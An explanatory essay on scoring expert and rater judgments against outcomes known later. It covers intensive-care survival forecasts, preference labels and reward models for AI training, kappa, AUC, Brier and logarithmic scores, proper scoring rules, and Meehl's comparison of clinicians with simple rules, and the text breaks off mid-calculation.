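# Scoring expert judgments against outcomes that resolve later

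## What does it mean to score a judgment against a later outcome?

People often ask experts to predict whether a patient will live, a prisoner will reoffend after release, or a government will fall. One way to learn how good these predictions are is to write each one down and compare it with what later happens. Researchers have done this since the 1920s in prisons, hospitals and the study of politics. The same method could apply to a newer kind of judgment. Companies that build AI systems pay people, sometimes specialists, to say which of two AI answers is better, then train their systems on those judgments.

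A study from intensive care gives a simple example of the method. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023) followed 961 patients on ventilators in Austria, France and Switzerland. Soon after ventilation began, a nurse, a junior doctor and an attending physician (a senior doctor) each marked the patient's chance of being alive in 28 days on a line from 0 (no chance) to 100 (certain survival). The researchers later checked with the hospital, the patients, their families or their family doctors to learn who had lived. Within 28 days, 252 patients (26.2%) had died.

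A mark of 30 means that about three in ten such patients should survive, so a nurse who gave it to a patient who then survived was not necessarily wrong. But if nurses mark 30 for a hundred patients and fifty of them live, the marks are too low. Similarly, when staff here put the chance of survival between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher. Yet the same staff distinguished likely survivors from likely deaths at least as well as statistical models did. The choice of scoring formula matters because the same marks can separate survivors from deaths well and still understate the chance of survival.

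### The four parts of the design

This is a test because the staff recorded their judgments before the outcome, the researchers recorded the outcome independently of those judgments, the judgments were compared with another way of predicting the outcome, and there were enough cases for luck to average out.

Recording a judgment before the outcome is known keeps the outcome from influencing it. A doctor who explains on day 29 how the patient had looked on day 1 already knows what happened, and that knowledge can distort the account. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication and two failures for Baruch Fischhoff's classic 1975 experiment on the bias. Whether or not that experiment holds up, there is still reason to record judgments first, because someone who writes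 one down afterwards can simply copy the result.

The outcome also has to be kept independent of the judgment. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Psychiatric staff rated each patient's prospects at a conference before treatment and the patient's improvement at a staff meeting afterwards. Grove and Meehl infer that the forecasts probably influenced the later ratings and made the staff look more accurate than they were. Expectations are much less likely to bias a record of death, but a team that expects a patient to die may withhold treatment and so help the forecast come true. Boeck and colleagues had no details of such decisions and could not rule this out.

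A raw percentage means little without a rival to compare it with. In the 1880s the American forecaster John Finley issued 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 called for tornadoes and the rest for none, and claimed that at least 95.6% were accurate. According to a history by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, he would have been right 98.2% of the time by forecasting "no tornadoes" every day. That rival uses only the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in the whole group of cases. More demanding rivals are also simple rules, which here means fixed procedures, such as a checklist or a short formula, that turn recorded facts into a prediction. Professional judgment is instead a conclusion that a trained person reaches by weighing the information in their head. Boeck and colleagues compared their doctors' and nurses' judgments with two standard scores of how ill a patient is, and with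 models that they built from up to 62 measurements. They built those models on the first half of each centre's patients and tested them on the second half, so the models also had to predict cases that hadn't been used to build them.

The comparison also has to be fair. When Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies that compared professional judgment with rules, they left out studies in which the two sides had predicted different people, since one side might have had easier cases. They were also wary of studies that let clinicians reserve judgment while the rule had to predict for everyone. That had happened in what they believe to be the earliest comparison, a 1928 study of parole in Illinois, where prison psychiatrists reached no decision on a sizable share of the prisoners. They allowed the professional to have more information than the rule, but not less, so that missing information couldn't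 explain a win for the rule.

Scoring many cases answers an old objection. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, no single delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, since each will either reoffend or not for reasons in his own life. Allport may well have been right, and that is why one case can't settle whether "80%" was a good estimate, though a hundred such estimates can. The psychologist Paul Meehl accepted that a clinician might spot something in a patient that no table contains, but replied that once the clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially", that is, by counting hits and misses. In Recht's formal version, the judge fixes the score in advance and averages it over everyone in the study. The number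 of people needed depends on how small a difference one hopes to detect. Boeck and colleagues expected a quarter of the people in their study to die, and planned for groups of 450 to have a 90% chance of telling a weak predictor from a worthless one.

Three research traditions have used this design. The oldest, shaped by Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, compares professional judgment with simple rules that use the same facts. In medicine, researchers compare a doctor's diagnosis or prognosis with a later test, follow-up or autopsy. In politics, researchers ask experts how likely a war or an election result is, then check what happened once the date has passed.

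### Preference labels and reward models

People who judge AI answers usually face a different kind of check. A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, can write many different answers to one request. A company shows a person two of them, and the person picks the better one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents the resulting record, called a preference label, as four items: the request, the two answers and the choice.

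*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses labels. First, people rank answers. If several people ranked the same answers, the company combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. It then uses the results to train a second model, called the reward model, which can score any answer, including those no person has read. Finally, it adjusts the language model to write high-scoring answers more often. A few thousand choices can therefore shape a system's replies to requests that none of the raters saw. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the labels directly.

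To get from choices to scores, developers commonly use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score *r*<sub>A</sub> and answer B the score *r*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A leads by 1 point, and about 0.88 when A leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 88 raters in 100 picked A, the fitted scores will differ by about 2 points.

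Liu and colleagues interpret the probability as the share of a population that prefers one answer to the other, and treat each label as a random draw from that population. So 0.88 means that about 88 people in 100 would choose A. It doesn't mean that A has an 88% chance of working out better for whoever follows it, because the formula doesn't include what happens after the choice.

### Agreement is not accuracy

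Coyne names two common ways to check the raters. Designers can compare the labels with "gold" labels, an answer key they already hold, or measure how often raters agree with one another. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, used both. Three trained raters scored each answer, and raters dropped out if they kept failing attention checks. A more experienced team had labelled 210 of the items separately, and the raters matched that team 91% of the time on average. All three raters agreed 81% of the time. Other projects accept much lower agreement. *SocialArena* (2026) reports that three raters with four labels to choose from all agreed on 39.18% of items, compared with the 6.25% that random guessing would give. Agreement that far above chance shows that the raters were responding to something in the answers, but not what it was.

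An answer key can measure accuracy, depending on what it contains. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps 16,038 human votes separate from a collection of answers that existing benchmarks can mark right or wrong, for example by running code against tests. Scoring against that kind of key measures accuracy, but only on questions whose answers are already settled. The gold labels in *Play Favorites* were other raters' judgments, so the 91% is another agreement figure, in this case agreement with more senior colleagues.

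Agreement doesn't measure accuracy when raters share a mistake, because they can agree perfectly and all be wrong. For example, most people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg), according to *Hive Mind*, Scientific American's report on *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017).

A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two things can drift. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, and both always pick the longer one, which is in fact the better one in only 40 pairs. They agree 100 times and are right 40 times. Now take two more careful raters who are each right 80% of the time and whose mistakes have nothing to do with each other. Both are right on 64 pairs and both wrong on 4, so they agree on just 68. Correcting for chance doesn't help. The usual correction is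 kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *P*<sub>e</sub> the share on which they would agree by chance. If each answer in a pair is equally likely to be picked, *P*<sub>e</sub> is 0.5. The raters who follow length then score a perfect 1, and the careful ones 0.36.

When two raters disagree on a question with one right answer out of two, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on a share *a* of cases, their average accuracy therefore can't be above (1 + *a*)/2, which is 84% for the careful pair. It can be as low as (1 − *a*)/2, which falls to zero as agreement becomes complete. High agreement removes one reason to doubt the raters, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

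James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, distinguishes reliability, or consistency, from validity, or measuring what one meant to measure. The distinction matters most with experts, because people with the same training have learned the same cues, including any false ones. James warns that a group of similar experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share. Adding more experts from the same background would not expose those biases.

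Some medical researchers report both agreement and accuracy. In *Multidisciplinary prognostic accuracy in severe frailty*, hospital professionals estimated whether frail older patients would live for less than a month, for one to three months, or longer. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.475 for survival at one month and 0.528 at three. Their accuracy ranged from 49.7% for the middle category to 75.8% for patients they expected to die within a month. The researchers had to follow the patients for 90 days to measure accuracy, because it can't be calculated from the kappas.

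### Liking and predicting

Scoring a judgment against an outcome assumes that the judgment can be right or wrong, which is often unclear for preference labels. Liu and colleagues note that there is typically no "true label" for a pair of answers, because different people may legitimately prefer different ones. Coyne finds that the instructions given to raters are similarly unclear. In an influential 2022 project, OpenAI's researchers told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which doesn't settle whether a rater should apply company policy, community standards or their own view. Coyne distinguishes labels that serve as evidence about a fact, and so can be mistaken, from labels that are closer to votes, where raters shouldn't be expected to agree closely.

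Suppose a doctor compares two AI answers to a patient with back pain and picks answer A, which recommends gentle exercise, over answer B, which recommends rest. The doctor may mean "I like A better", because it reads more clearly or has a kinder tone. No later event can show that to be false. Even if the patient gets worse and the doctor regrets the choice, the doctor still liked A at the time. Or the doctor may mean "A will turn out better", which is a forecast about the patient's back that later events can show to be false.

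The same click can record either meaning, and in practice it probably records a mixture. For the predictive part, *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training AI with feedback given after the event, uses the term "foresight value", which is the benefit a person expects from an interaction given their own prediction of what will follow. If the prediction is bad, the label will be too, even if the person was sincere.

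A preference does not become a forecast just because it is scored against a later outcome. Frick and colleagues hold that the ultimate test of a reward model is whether it helps to produce a good language model, so they trained language models with different reward models and let the public vote on the results. Those votes came later and were independent of the reward models' scores, so they are a proper outcome for a reward model, but they still record which answers people like. A researcher could score the doctor's choice as a forecast only if the doctor said in advance what "better" means and by when, for instance that there is a 70% chance that patients who follow A will report less pain after six weeks than similar patients who follow B.

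## How is a judgment scored once the outcome is known?

The right score depends on how much detail the judge recorded. If a doctor says only that answer A will turn out better, a researcher can only mark that judgment right or wrong. The researcher can check more if the doctor ranks twenty patients from most to least likely to recover, and more still if the doctor gives each patient a probability of recovery.

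### Yes-or-no calls: accuracy and kappa

Accuracy is the share of judgments that turn out to be correct. When one outcome is much more common than the other, as in Finley's tornado forecasts, a judge with no skill can still have very high accuracy.

Suppose a company tests new versions of its web pages against the old ones, and the new version wins 80 of 100 contests. A rater who tried to predict the winners picked the new version 90 times and was right 74 times. Only one set of results fits those numbers:

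| | New version won | Old version won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater picked new | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Rater picked old | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The rater was right 74% of the time, but the picks carried no information about the winner. The new version won 80% of the time whether the rater picked it (72 of 90) or the old version (8 of 10). Always picking the new version would have scored 80%.

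Kappa, the measure of agreement between two raters, also works with the outcome in place of the second rater. Someone who picked the new version 90% of the time at random would be right about a new winner in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of contests and about an old winner in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, which makes 74% by chance. So

$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.74}{1 - 0.74} = 0$$

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) had an AI model look at screenshots of two versions of a web page and predict which had won a trial with real customers. On the 33 new tests where all the model's repeated votes agreed, it was right 75.8% of the time. The new version had won 31 of those 33, so always picking it would have been right 93.9% of the time. The model picked the old version six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that the old version won. Its kappa was −0.10, but 33 tests are too few to show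 that it was worse than guessing.

Kappa's own weakness is that it varies with the base rate. If a judge catches 80% of the cases with the outcome and clears 80% of those without it, kappa is 0.60 when half of all cases have the outcome. It falls to 0.22 when only 5% do, although the judge is no worse. At extreme base rates, kappa becomes almost meaningless. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI-written analyses of legal reasoning, two sets of ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Most ratings had the same value, so the agreement expected by chance was very high.

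In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue against using kappa when there is an answer key, because it was designed to compare two fallible raters: "Correcting for chance is irrelevant when the ground truth is known." They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of cases with the outcome that the judge correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of cases without it that the judge correctly rules out). The web-page rater correctly identified 90% of the new winners (72 of 80) and 10% of the old ones (2 of 20), for a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as for a coin flip. The judge with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity scores 80% at any base rate.

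Balanced accuracy implicitly treats some mistakes as worse than others, though. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 83 of 1,000 AI responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of them and raised 133 false alarms. Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B scores higher on plain accuracy, by 90% to 85%, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%. Since A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, it is the better judge only if missing a violation is worse than raising four false alarms. Plain accuracy weights the two errors equally, while balanced accuracy weights a missed violation as heavily as about eleven false alarms, only because harmless responses were about eleven times as common.

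Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that in medicine that weighting should come from what happens to patients. They object to choosing cut-offs by the sum of sensitivity and specificity, because the two are almost never equally important in medical decisions. For women with an ovarian tumour, experts often recommend advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. That means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman who needs one.

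Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for pairs of options because shuffling left and right balances the labels, so that each side wins about half the time. But shuffling doesn't remove the base-rate problem. If the company had shuffled its web pages and recorded every pick as "left" or "right", chance agreement would have fallen to about 50%, and kappa for the same 74 correct picks would have risen to about 0.48, even though the rater knew no more than before. Always picking the new version would still have scored 80%. Kappa corrects only for chance agreement on the recorded categories, so it can't replace scoring a rival rule on the same pairs.

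Percentage agreement and kappa also need to cover the same cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human preference labels. On one collection, the judge with the highest kappa agreed with the humans 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but their percentage leaves out pairs that humans called ties, so the ties may explain part of the gap.

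### Rankings: AUC

If the judge has ranked the cases or rated them on a scale, a researcher can calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off.

The calculation needs nothing more than counting. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the ratings of one reader who looked at CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems and marked each from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). In truth 51 were abnormal and 58 normal, which makes 51 × 58 = 2,958 possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs, the two tied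 in 310, and the normal scan had the higher rating in 161. Counting each tie as half,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{2487 + 155}{2958} = 0.893$$

AUC is therefore a kind of accuracy on pairs. Hanley and McNeil point out that it equals the score in a forced-choice experiment, where the reader sees one normal and one abnormal scan together and has to say which is which. A preference label is also a forced choice. Among pairs of AI answers where exactly one turns out well, the share in which the rater picked that answer can be read like an AUC, with 0.5 for guessing.

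The CT calculation compares any abnormal scan with any normal one, while a preference pair holds two answers to the same request. Answers to easy requests turn out well more often, so a judge who can only tell easy requests from hard ones will get a good AUC over answers to many different requests. The same judge may still be very bad at choosing between two answers to one request. To test whether a judge can do this, the researcher has to count only pairs that share a request.

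AUC also depends only on how cases are ranked. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and that had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10% needed for advanced surgery. The intensive-care staff in Boeck and colleagues' study had a mild version of the same fault. They ranked patients well but were too pessimistic about many of them.

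Some researchers advise against AUC when the outcome is rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. I think their point is properly about what AUC measures, which is ranking, and ranking means the same thing at any base rate. They add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

### Probabilities: the Brier and logarithmic scores

Probabilities can be wrong in level as well as in order, and the Brier score responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes *y*, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

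$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranged from 0 to 2 and was exactly twice the modern score, which counts only one of those errors.

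Suppose a judge gives five cases a probability of 0.9, and four of the events occur. The judge gives five other cases 0.3, and one occurs. The squared errors add up to 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 for the first group and 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.85 for the second. The judge's score is the average over all ten cases, 1.70 / 10 = 0.17. Forecasting 0.5 every time, which matches the share of events that occurred, would have scored 0.25.

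Suppose an overconfident judge gives each of ten events a probability of 0.8, and six occur. The judge's score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64)/10 = 0.28. Giving each event the base rate of 0.6 would have earned a better score, 0.24. Both forecasts would have the same accuracy, because each calls every event likely and is right six times in ten.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) omits the minus sign, which makes higher scores better. The first judge averages 0.54, against 0.69 for always saying 0.5. The overconfident judge averages 0.78, against 0.67 for always giving the base rate.

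The two scores treat extreme mistakes differently. A judge who is 99% sure and wrong gets 0.98 on the Brier score and 4.6 on the logarithmic score. At 99.99%, the scores are 1.00 and 9.2. At 100%, the logarithmic score is infinite, so a single such mistake makes the judge's average infinite too. That may suit a setting where people act on claims of certainty, but it is awkward with raters who type 100 to mean "very sure". Developers of reward models already use the logarithmic score, because fitting a model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible is the same as minimising its average logarithmic score on those choices.

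### Why honest probabilities score best

Brier worried that forecasters would choose whatever forecast would score well instead of the one they believed. A scoring rule is proper if judges get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gives a worse expected score.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. Suppose a judge believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. By the judge's own lights, the expected score is

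$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

If a judge believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*. A judge who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, 0.25 if they report 50%, and 0.30 if they report 100%. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), and setting its slope to zero again gives *p* = *q*.

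Some sensible-looking formulas don't reward honest forecasts over dishonest ones. If the score is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring, a judge who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule encourages exaggeration. Accuracy has a milder flaw. Gneiting and Raftery class it as proper but not strictly proper, because a judge who believes 70% loses nothing by saying 51% or 99%, as long as the forecast stays on the same side of 50%.

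Recht points out that among people whose recorded facts are identical, the single forecast with the best Brier score is the share of them who have the outcome. This gives rules based on past frequencies a natural advantage. The case for proper scoring rules also depends on judges wanting the best average score. Someone competing for a single first prize may prefer to gamble on extreme forecasts.

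### Splitting the Brier score

A score of 0.17 doesn't show what the judge did well or badly. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divides it into three parts. Group the cases by the probability stated, and write *n*<sub>k</sub> for the number of cases in group *k*, *p*<sub>k</sub> for the stated probability, *f*<sub>k</sub> for the share of events that occurred, and *f* for the base rate over all cases. Then

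$$\text{Brier score} = f(1-f) - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - f)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - p_k)^2$$

The first part is the uncertainty that comes with the base rate. The second, which Murphy called "resolution", measures discrimination, or how far the judge's groups differ from the average. The third is calibration error, which Murphy called "reliability", though he did not mean agreement between raters.

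For the judge who said 0.9 and 0.3, the base rate is 0.5, so the uncertainty is 0.25. Events occurred in 80% of the cases given 0.9 and 20% of those given 0.3. Both rates are 0.3 from the base rate, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Both forecasts were 0.1 too high, so calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. The score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17. The overconfident judge scores 0.24 − 0 + 0.04 = 0.28, where discrimination is zero because every forecast was the same.

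Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to get the same numbers. It replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened in that group, so 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. This improves the score from 0.17 to 0.16, and the difference of 0.01 is the calibration error. The discrimination is 0.09, the difference between 0.16 and the base rate's score of 0.25. As Zhu and Ebert note, a statistical correction can repair calibration afterwards but can't add discrimination. For example, correcting the overconfident judge's 0.8 to 0.6 would only reproduce the base rate.

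Ten cases are too few to show that the expert is overconfident. If the true chance in the first group was 0.9, there would still be a 41% chance that four or fewer of the five events would occur, so the apparent overconfidence could easily be luck. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the point that a split computed from a sample overstates what recalibration could achieve. The problem is worst when almost every case has its own probability, because most groups then hold a single case and the observed frequency in each of those groups can only be 0 or 1.

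The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different groups of people can't be compared directly. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a doctor who tells everyone that their risk is zero scores 0.01, far better than 0.17, but identifies none of the patients who have it. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* also warns against the reverse mistake of assuming that a poor score means poor probabilities. If everyone's true risk is close to the average, even perfect probabilities will score about the same as predicting the base rate for everyone.

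A good Brier score also doesn't establish that a forecast is good for making a particular decision, as *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* argues. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score in effect gives equal weight to every possible trade-off between false positives and false negatives. The clinicians whom Van Calster and colleagues consulted about ovarian surgery would consider only cut-offs between 5% and 40%, so a model's good score could come from its performance outside that range.

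### Scoring a preference label with a stated confidence

A preference label becomes much more informative if the rater adds a probability. Suppose a doctor is 70% confident that answer A will turn out better than answer B. If A does turn out better, the Brier score is 0.3² = 0.09 and the logarithmic score is 0.36. If B turns out better, the scores are 0.7² = 0.49 and 1.20. Confidence in the chosen answer runs from 50% to 100%, since a rater with less than 50% confidence in an answer should have picked the other one.

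If two raters only click their choices and each is right on 70 of 100 pairs, their records are identical. Suppose they also state their confidence, and one always says 70% while the other always says 95%. The first gets a Brier score of 0.21 and the second gets 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. A researcher who has only the clicks could treat each one as a claim of certainty, but the Brier score would then equal the error rate, 0.30, and the logarithmic score would be infinite after the first mistake.

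Scorers can also check whether more confident calls are more accurate. Dooskin treated the margin between the AI model's votes as its confidence. Among web-page tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.11 over all tests and 0.31 over the roughly half with a wide margin. But Dooskin had tried several cut-offs, and the plausible range for the higher figure ran from 0.03 to 0.56. In a later check on fresh tests, the 33 unanimous calls scored −0.10, which shows why confidence should also be scored on new cases.

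### Skill scores

A skill score states a result relative to a rival forecast on the same cases. For the Brier score, where perfection is 0, it is

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the judge}}{\text{Brier score of the rival}}$$

A perfect judge has a skill of 1, one who only matches the comparison forecast has a skill of 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill. Compared with the base rate, the judge who scored 0.17 has a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.25 = 0.32, and the overconfident judge, who scored 0.28, has a skill of 1 − 0.28/0.24 = −0.17.

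A skill score depends heavily on the forecast used for comparison. Siegert calls the base rate "often a poor choice" because a better fallback is usually available, and gives an example from forecasts of European summer temperatures between 1983 and 2009. The forecasts averaged 0.138 on a score related to the Brier score but designed for quantities such as temperature. The long-run record, used as a forecast, scored 0.215, so the forecasts had a skill of about 36% against it. But summers were getting warmer, and a simple formula based on the previous summer scored 0.179, so the skill against that formula was only about 23%. Likewise, if a checklist had scored 0.15 on the ten cases above, the judge's skill would be −0.13 against the checklist, compared with 0.32 against the base rate.

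Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the rival always says 20%, and a doctor believes that one patient's risk is 50%. The rival scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by the rival's score makes the doctor's error count sixteen times as much when the event doesn't happen. The doctor would maximise expected skill on that patient by saying about 6%. Gneiting and Raftery report Murphy's finding that the gain from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. The remedy is to average the Brier scores over all cases, then divide once.

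Kappa has the same form as a skill score, with a random guesser as the baseline. The web-page rater's 74% gave a kappa of 0 because that guesser would also get 74%. If the baseline is instead the rule "always pick the new version", which gets 80%, the rater's skill is (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

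## Do professionals predict better than simple rules?

A 1928 parole study from Illinois compared a checklist's predictions with those of prison psychiatrists. The sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 3,000 released men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, to see which of 21 facts were associated with breaking parole. These facts included the type of offence, the length of the sentence, the man's age and whether he had held a job. A man earned one point for each fact that put him in a group that violated parole less often than average, and his total was the prediction (Schuessler 1955, *Parole Prediction*).

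Burgess's table, which Schuessler reprints, covers 1,000 men, 285 of whom broke parole. Only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points did, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. Counting pairs of one violator and one non-violator, as with the CT scans, gives the checklist an AUC of 0.79.

Two psychiatrists had sorted prisoners into likely successes, likely violators and doubtful cases. To compare the checklist with them, someone has to choose a number of points above which it counts as forecasting success:

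| | Correct when forecasting success | Correct when forecasting violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Checklist, success from 10 points | 86% | 51% |
| Checklist, success from 7 points | 76% | 69% |

How the psychiatrists compare with the checklist depends on the cut-off. Meehl's 1954 book gives the figures in the last row, according to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, an online collection of extracts. By those figures, the psychiatrists were slightly better at forecasting success and much worse at forecasting violation. Recht uses the 10-point cut-off, at which the checklist equals or beats both psychiatrists at forecasting both outcomes.

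Neither version of the checklist does much better than the base rate. Forecasting success for all 1,000 men would have been right 71.5% of the time. The checklist was right 72.2% of the time with a cut-off of 10 points and 75.7% with a cut-off of 7. The first psychiatrist's forecasts of violation look worse still, because their 30% accuracy is about what picking men at random would have achieved. That assumes the psychiatrist's cases were typical, which nobody can check because Burgess didn't report how many men the psychiatrists called doubtful.

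The checklist also had an unfair advantage, because Burgess tested it on the same men whose records he had used to build it. Grove and Meehl consider this advantage negligible, since the sample was large and Burgess didn't tune any weights. They also say that expert opinion determined which facts counted as favourable. But according to Schuessler, Burgess used the violation rates to decide which facts earned a point, which would make the advantage larger.

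### Meehl's question

In Recht's formulation, Meehl asked whether professionals or rules based on past frequencies predict more accurately when there are only a few possible outcomes and the data are fixed. Both sides predict the same cases from the same facts, so the comparison tests how well each combines them. The facts can be of any kind, including a psychiatrist's impressions from an interview, as long as someone records them in a form the rule can use. Meehl thought professionals were indispensable for open-ended questions.

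A study of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota in 1939 compared counsellors' predictions with those from an equation. A clerk put two numbers, high-school rank and the score on an aptitude test, into an equation researchers had derived from earlier students. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw the same two numbers, further test scores, a personality inventory, and an eight-page form the student had filled in. They also interviewed the student.

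The researcher, Theodore Sarbin, then compared both sets of predictions with the students' first-term grades using correlation, which is 1 when predictions and grades rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For women, the counsellors' correlation was 0.69 and the clerk's was 0.70. For men, the counsellors' was 0.35 and the clerk's was 0.45. The study found no sign that the counsellors' extra information, or the hours they spent gathering it, made their predictions more accurate.

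Another early study scored its counsellors individually, so the average could not hide a gifted one. The 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven did worse than an equation that used two numbers, and the other three beat it by no more than luck could explain.

Meehl found 16 to 20 comparisons, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the professional or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because of a statistical error. In 1954 Meehl was more cautious than his reputation suggests, and didn't think the evidence yet justified a strong general claim. He noted that almost all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime, or recovery from serious mental illness, that some of the formulas had never been tested on new cases, and that little was known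 about how skilled the professionals were.

### Why adding up the facts works so well

Burgess gave every fact one point, which seems crude. A long criminal record is surely a better predictor than the nationality of a prisoner's father, which was also on the list. The usual way to do better is to fit a formula, using past cases to find the weights that make the weighted sum of the facts match the outcome most closely.

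Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that careful weighting often isn't worth the trouble. His alternative was to put the facts on a common scale, make sure that each one counts in the right direction, and add them up. He compared the two approaches with human judges on five prediction tasks. The figures are correlations with the outcome:

| Task | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
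|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Teachers' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that researchers gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the average judge on every task. They also beat the fitted formulas on the student tasks, but did clearly worse than them on the psychiatric one. The amount of data probably explains much of this difference. Dawes estimated that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per fact before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The psychiatric data had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per score, while the Illinois data had only nine students per fact, so few that the fitted weights partly reflect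 chance.

Some arithmetic shows why wrong weights do so little harm. Suppose two facts are unrelated to each other and have the same spread, and the ideal formula gives the first twice the weight of the second. The correlation between the equal-weight sum and the ideal one is

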